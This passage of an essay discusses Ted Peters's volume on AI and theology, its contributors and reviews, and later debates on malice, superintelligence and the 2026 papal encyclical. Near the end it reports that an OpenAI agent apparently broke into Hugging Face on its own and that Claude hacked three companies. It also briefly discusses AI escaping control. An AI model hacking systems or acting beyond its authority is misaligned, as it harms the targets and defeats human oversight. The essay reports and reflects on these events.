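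A developer cannot solve this by training a model only on religious writing, because too little of it exists to teach a model fluent language. The model has to learn from general text, some of it unsafe, and the developer can then adjust its behaviour with further training. But guardrails that steer a chatbot away from talk of suicide may also steer it away from the spiritual conversation that a human counsellor would want to have. Users also cannot tell whether a developer spent months testing an app or put it together over a long weekend.

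Graves differs from both Peters and Herzfeld on what AI means for human dignity. Peters gives most weight to selfhood, and Herzfeld to relationship. Graves observes that AI now challenges reason, creativity and even relationship, since some people have romantic attachments to chatbots. Herzfeld could answer that such attachments are one-sided. Graves doesn't need to settle the matter, because he thinks people deserve dignity even if they are not unique. If humans are natural beings whom God loves, a machine with the same abilities doesn't lessen their dignity. He even asks who could say that God couldn't use an AI that grew spiritually.

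### Sampath's robot theologian and Weissenbacher's question

Rajesh Sampath, a philosopher, had imagined such an AI in the 2018 volume. His title refers to Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher of technology, but later discussion of the essay has centred on a thought experiment in which an intelligent robot reads the New Testament as if it were written for and about robots. The robot might understand Christ, the divine Word, as a program that existed eternally as code in the mind of God. His death and resurrection would be the program switching itself off and on. His miraculous conception would mean that the code appeared at a time when no human culture could have written it.

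Sampath argues that this reading contradicts neither the Bible nor the orthodox creeds. Robots and humans would agree on why God acted but not on how. He then asks why the church should prefer the human version, and sees the example as a reason to work for a more inclusive and pluralistic theology. His supporters can point out that Christianity has before come to include the perspectives of people it had excluded.

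One objection is that Sampath treats doctrine as a set of sentences to satisfy, when many theologians think that words only approximate what believers hold. Even if doctrine were such a set, it is hard to see how a program could satisfy it, because the Council of Chalcedon, which defined the orthodox position in 451, declared Christ fully human, with a human body as well as a soul.

Alan Weissenbacher's essay is closer to Peters's. Its title mentions salvation, extinction, "faulty assumptions" and original sin, and a later theological discussion cites its first page on whether fallen humanity could ever build holiness into a machine. The worry there is that AI, though not itself evil, would reflect its makers' moral failings. This is a more modest claim than saying machines inherit sin, and it fits the evidence on biased training data.

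The other three essays are publicly known only by their titles. Neville Rochow, an Australian barrister, wrote about the future of rights and freedoms, Martinez Hewlett wrote about AI in recent literature, and Dan Peterson wrote about the faith of droids.

### Harm without a villain

Of the contributors whose positions are on record, Weissenbacher is closest to Peters, since he also asks what sinful makers can produce. Sampath accepts that robots can be intelligent, which Peters doubts, but he is interested in living alongside them rather than being replaced by them. Checketts's argument requires machines that can do most human work, though they need not surpass human intelligence in every respect. Herzfeld's requires only machines that people find enchanting, and those already exist.

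Peters has continued to emphasize other dangers. In his November 2025 column for Patheos, he named two that worry people about AI, that a superintelligence will make humanity extinct and that bad actors will use AI to dominate the world. Neither covers cases where nobody intends harm and no machine escapes control, such as an employer who automates a warehouse to stay in business, or a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening because it is always kind to him.

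Peters acknowledges such cases. In the same column, he quotes with approval a joint Jewish and Christian statement, written at the Vatican's invitation, urging people to reject AI systems that replace friends, romantic partners and religious authorities. That position is consistent with Herzfeld's. Peters also welcomes a petition to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Such a prohibition might prevent the extinction he fears, but it would not help the warehouse worker or the lonely man.

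## How was the book received, and how did its argument change?

The 2018 volume seems to have gone unreviewed, and few scholars cited it. The fullest discussion of any of its essays is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (2022), an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*. In it, Marius Dorobantu, a theologian in Amsterdam, discusses Weissenbacher and Sampath.

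Dorobantu brings in Weissenbacher while discussing Edmund Furse, a computer scientist who suggested in 1986 that programmers might one day model a saint and watch how it behaved. Dorobantu thinks the plan is circular, because the programmers would need either a complete theory of holiness or millions of labelled examples of it, and people who could agree on those would not need the machine. He adds Weissenbacher's worry about fallen makers as a theological objection alongside the technical ones.

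Dorobantu gives Sampath's robot theologian more room. He objects to Sampath's rigid idea of doctrine and doubts that doctrine would decide whether a church accepted a robot's reading of the Bible. He cites the religious scholars Laura Ammon and Randall Reed, who compared sixteenth-century church debates about Native Americans with recent ones about LGBT people and concluded that theological arguments had surprisingly little effect on whom churches accepted. If they are right, a robot's standing in society would matter more than its orthodoxy.

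Neither passage is about utopia or extinction. Dorobantu quotes a 2022 article, rather than the chapter, for Peters's view that a machine has no conscious self.

Two surveys of the field leave the book out. For *Artificial Intelligence and Theology* (2022), Lluís Oviedo searched *Zygon*'s website and Google Scholar and sorted what he found into four areas: ethics, apocalyptic threats, human nature, and AI as magic or religion. The 2018 volume has something on each, but Oviedo cites only older articles by Herzfeld. He relied on the first pages of the Google Scholar results, where a journal issue from a small Adelaide press was unlikely to appear. He also remarks that theologians are less interested in transhumanism, which was half of the book's subject. Brady Beard's *Artificial Intelligence and Theology* (2024), a reading guide for theological librarians, lists a later article by Checketts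 on AI and the poor but not the book.

### The expanded edition

ATF Press released *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA* on 31 October 2024, the same month as Beard's guide. The publisher lists it at 548 pages, about three times the length of the original. In his review, Beard counts 27 chapters, two editorials and a foreword.

The expanded edition has three parts, covering AI, IA and Frankenfear; culture, religion and ethics; and whether there is really an "I" in "AI" or "IA". In 2018 the publisher had put that last question first and made the others depend on it. Now it follows many chapters on what people should do about AI whether or not it is intelligent. This order suits the subject better, because AI was already changing people's lives while philosophers disagreed about whether it could think.

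The second edition still opens with Herzfeld's essay and almost certainly keeps Peters's own chapter. The greatest change is the addition of Muslim, Confucian, Eastern Orthodox and African perspectives to what had largely been a conversation among Western Christians in the first edition.

Ali-Reza Bhojani introduces Islamic ethics. According to Beard, Bhojani says that Muslims typically believe God has a view on everything, and he focuses on what right action would be. Beard found this so similar to the essay by the Catholic theologian Brian Patrick Green that he reread Green, who describes God as an "artificer" and technology as a gift that people can use for good or evil.

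Sunday Akande and Oluwatobi Ife-Adediran come closest to challenging Peters. They think a virtuous AI is possible if virtuous people build it on virtuous values. They call an AI virtuous if it contributes to African liberation and decolonisation, so its developers would have to work with African communities and free it from racial bias and neocolonial control. Peters doubts that sinful people could make something sinless, and their view is compatible with his because a virtuous system could still have faults. But his doctrine of sin applies equally to every maker, whereas Akande and Ife-Adediran ask who is making the system and who gains from it, which gives a developer much more to act on.

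Hermina Nedelescu's view is closer to Peters's. She draws on theosis, the Orthodox teaching that people come to share in the life of God, and argues that AI can neither strengthen nor weaken the soul's capacity to centre itself in God. In her view, only the Holy Spirit can reshape a soul, which is what Peters means when he leaves the healing of sin to *adventus*.

Lawrence Whitney uses Confucianism to explain why China often accepts new AI more readily than much of Europe does. He argues that Confucianism is less concerned with abstract values than with fitting one's conduct to given roles and circumstances, so people can more easily absorb AI tools into daily life. That may be part of the reason, but government policy could explain as much. Peters discusses Chinese AI in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Ahmed Khater* (2026), an instalment of his newsletter Voice of Public Theology. He describes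 state rules requiring frontier systems to uphold "core socialist values" and does not mention Confucius.

### The reviews

Beard's review is favourable but mixed. He calls the book a "course in a book" and recommends it most to a scholar or theologian who wants to "dip a toe" into AI ethics and religion. He says the non-Western essays widened his own ethical horizons, and he plans to use the collection in his teaching. But he finds some chapters strong and others "routine and required". The titles of the three parts gave him little idea of their contents, and he could not see why certain essays appeared where they did. He also wanted an index and a full bibliography, and suggests that the book may lack them because it is also a volume of a journal. His review appeared with AI and Faith, a network that Peters helped to found, but this connection does not seem to have kept him from criticising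 the book.

Julius Trugenberger's review in the theology journal *Dialog* was warmer. He praised the book's openness to other religions, which he called rare in writing on AI and faith. He noticed a tacit agreement throughout the book that religious people have little reason for euphoria about AI, and he endorsed Peters's call for caution.

Trugenberger also thinks the contributors pay too little attention to AI in medicine, where he sees its opportunities and risks as most closely entangled, and to the economic hopes that nearly every country has placed in AI. He asks who will help people cope if those hopes fail. The medical gap matters more for Peters's argument. Medicine is Peters's own best example of technology worth welcoming, so a book with "promise" in its title needed to cover what AI can do for patients. The economic gap is surprising because the first edition ended with Checketts's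 essay on automation.

A third review, by Lechang Luke Cheng, fills five pages of the August 2026 issue of *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences*.

Neither Beard nor Trugenberger tests Peters's central claim that the human problem lies in the will. Beard discusses four essays, but not Peters's. Trugenberger says Peters's question about sinful makers is the right one to ask, but does not consider how a transhumanist might answer it.

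### The pause letter and human malice

Peters's views continued to change before the expanded edition came out. In a June 2023 column for Patheos, he announced that he had signed the pause letter and told readers that their fears should not focus on superintelligence or a posthuman species. He wrote, "what we should rightly fear is malice. Human malice. Not AI malice."

The letter's signatories fear propaganda, much of it malicious, but they also fear machines taking over jobs, replacing people or escaping control, which could happen without anyone wishing harm.

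Peters wanted the pause to give lawmakers time to act. He thinks only enforced law can curb sin, and he pointed to the regulation the European Commission was preparing. But a pause in training is a poor remedy for malice, because swindlers and propagandists could have kept using existing systems. A pause makes most sense to someone who fears that the next system might be impossible to control.

Peters ended the column with that fear and, like Herzfeld, used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. In Goethe's poem the master returns in time to stop the flood, but Peters warned that no master sorcerer will come to rescue us. Because the apprentice means no harm, his story illustrates the letter's warning better than the column's advice about what to fear.

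Within a year Peters was paying much attention to superintelligence. In the 2024 paper on cybertheology, he took up a problem raised by the writer Calum Chace: people would need a superintelligence to be well disposed towards humans, and if they built many, they would also need the machines to get along with one another. Peters imagined a chess game in which several queens fight for control and humans are the pawns.

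In the same paper, Peters warns that even if engineers prevent extinction, AI could make the largest technology companies far more powerful and deepen economic injustice. This could happen without malice or superintelligence. He draws on the scholar Kate Crawford, who argues that AI depends on large amounts of capital and tends to serve those who already have power.

In May 2025, Christian leaders wrote to President Trump that they wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. Peters co-signed this letter, which seems to contradict the first one. In his November column for Patheos, he wrote that he had signed because he thought the letter fairly well worded. He also welcomed the call to prohibit superintelligence in that column.

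Calls to accelerate AI and to prohibit it are compatible if they apply to different kinds of AI. The May letter makes that distinction, asking for tools that cure diseases and rejecting autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. In practice the two are hard to separate, because laboratories build general-purpose models, and improvements that help a model plan a long experiment may also help it act without supervision. A regulator would have to decide when a tool becomes too capable, and Peters does not suggest how.

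### Testing the focus on malice

In the 2023 column, Peters supported his focus on malice with *Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 experts who expected AI to make attacks especially effective, finely targeted and hard to trace.

The experts asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers to prevent such misuse. That would limit what malicious people could do, though it would not change anyone's will. Peters hopes for the same limits from law.

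Events in 2026 fit his account less well. Peters opened his newsletter debate with Tirosh-Samuelson by noting that the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face was not the only one. The AI company Anthropic had reported that its model Claude had hacked into three other companies.

Peters describes the OpenAI agent as acting on its own, so no human attacker was directing it. If AI has no self, as he has usually held, neither model could have wished anyone harm. Yet he compared the agent to an escaped zoo tiger that had become a predator. The comparison conveys the danger, but it also implies that the machine has an appetite, although Peters himself warns against personifying AI. Herzfeld's broom would be a closer comparison because it does its damage without wanting anything.

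Ahmed Khater, a scholar of Islamic studies in Berkeley, offers a better way to think about such cases in his contribution to the newsletter. He would apply to AI the principles that classical Muslim jurists used to decide who is liable for harm done through a tool, a trained animal or a hired worker. Khater explains that the jurists distinguished direct from indirect causation and considered negligence, control and delegated authority. Under these principles, a designer, an operator or a company could be liable for an AI system's actions without having intended them. Peters agreed, and wrote that people cannot give up their moral or legal responsibility for what AI does.

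Peters could easily fit negligence into his theology, since Christians have long counted carelessness among the sins, and he says in the 2023 column that the thing to fear is sin. But the remedy depends on whether the danger is malice or negligence. Laws against malice deter and punish attackers. To prevent negligence, a government might require inspections and safer test procedures, and would have to apply them to well-meaning laboratories too.

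### Disarming AI

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on AI and human dignity. The pope demanded that AI be "disarmed". Peters applauded the encyclical in *Magnifica Humanitas: AI and Faith at the Vatican* (2026), an article for AI and Faith, and asked legislators and business leaders to listen.

Tirosh-Samuelson contrasted the pope's wish to disarm AI with her own call in the newsletter debate for careful regulation of AI research. The two positions are closer than they sound. The National Catholic Bioethics Center, in *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, quotes the pope's explanation that disarming AI means "preventing it from dominating humanity", without rejecting technology. He also wants to free it from monopoly control and open it to public debate. A commentary from the Social Science Research Council, an American research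 organisation, interprets disarming as giving up the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power. Regulation would be one way to do all this, and Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone*, says the encyclical calls for AI to be both disarmed and regulated.

Peters also favours regulation, but he does not contrast it with the pope's demand. He wants religious and governmental authorities to write "guidelines and guardrails" into public policy. However, he reads "disarm" more narrowly than the pope does. In the instalment with Khater, he says the pope wants to disarm advances that could lead to a superintelligent species that outlives humanity. The 2018 book addresses that possibility. The pope's definition would also apply to a company that used ordinary software to dominate a market, the danger Peters had described in 2024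 with Crawford's help.

The newsletter debates also gave Peters a new argument against replacement, based on dignity. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* (2026), he discusses Bostrom's distinction between dignity as a kind of excellence, which some people have and others lack, and dignity as a worth that every person has equally. If dignity is an excellence, technology could increase it, and an enhanced posthuman might have more of it than any human. Peters defends equal worth and says he would not want to risk surrendering it, even if the metaphysics behind it "is being superseded".

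That cautious argument depends on fewer assumptions than his argument from grace. Someone who doubts that equal dignity has any foundation in God or nature can still fear what would happen to weaker people if society abandoned the idea.

Sanz de la Fuente, an ethicist who works on technology and theology, agrees with Peters that humanity's basic problem is a lack of love and that AI will not bring salvation. She still supports developing AI, even towards a posthuman species, as long as people guide it with agape. Peters had used agape to argue against faith in a posthuman future, but her position shows that a person can rank love above intelligence and still welcome posthumans.

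Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion, goes further in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026). He writes that an oak, a sparrow and a human being are each precious in God's creation, and he can imagine humans and posthumans living together in harmony. If he is right, a posthuman future need not involve human extinction. In Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?*, Peters had described his original treatment of AI and IA as "a fork in the road" between utopia and extinction, and Mercer is proposing a third possibility.

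Peters's reply praises Mercer for seeing that technology cannot save people from sin, but it does not address coexistence. His 2024 chess game suggests what he might have said. Oaks and sparrows survive near people largely because people leave them room, and humans living beside a much more powerful species would likewise depend on that species to leave them room.
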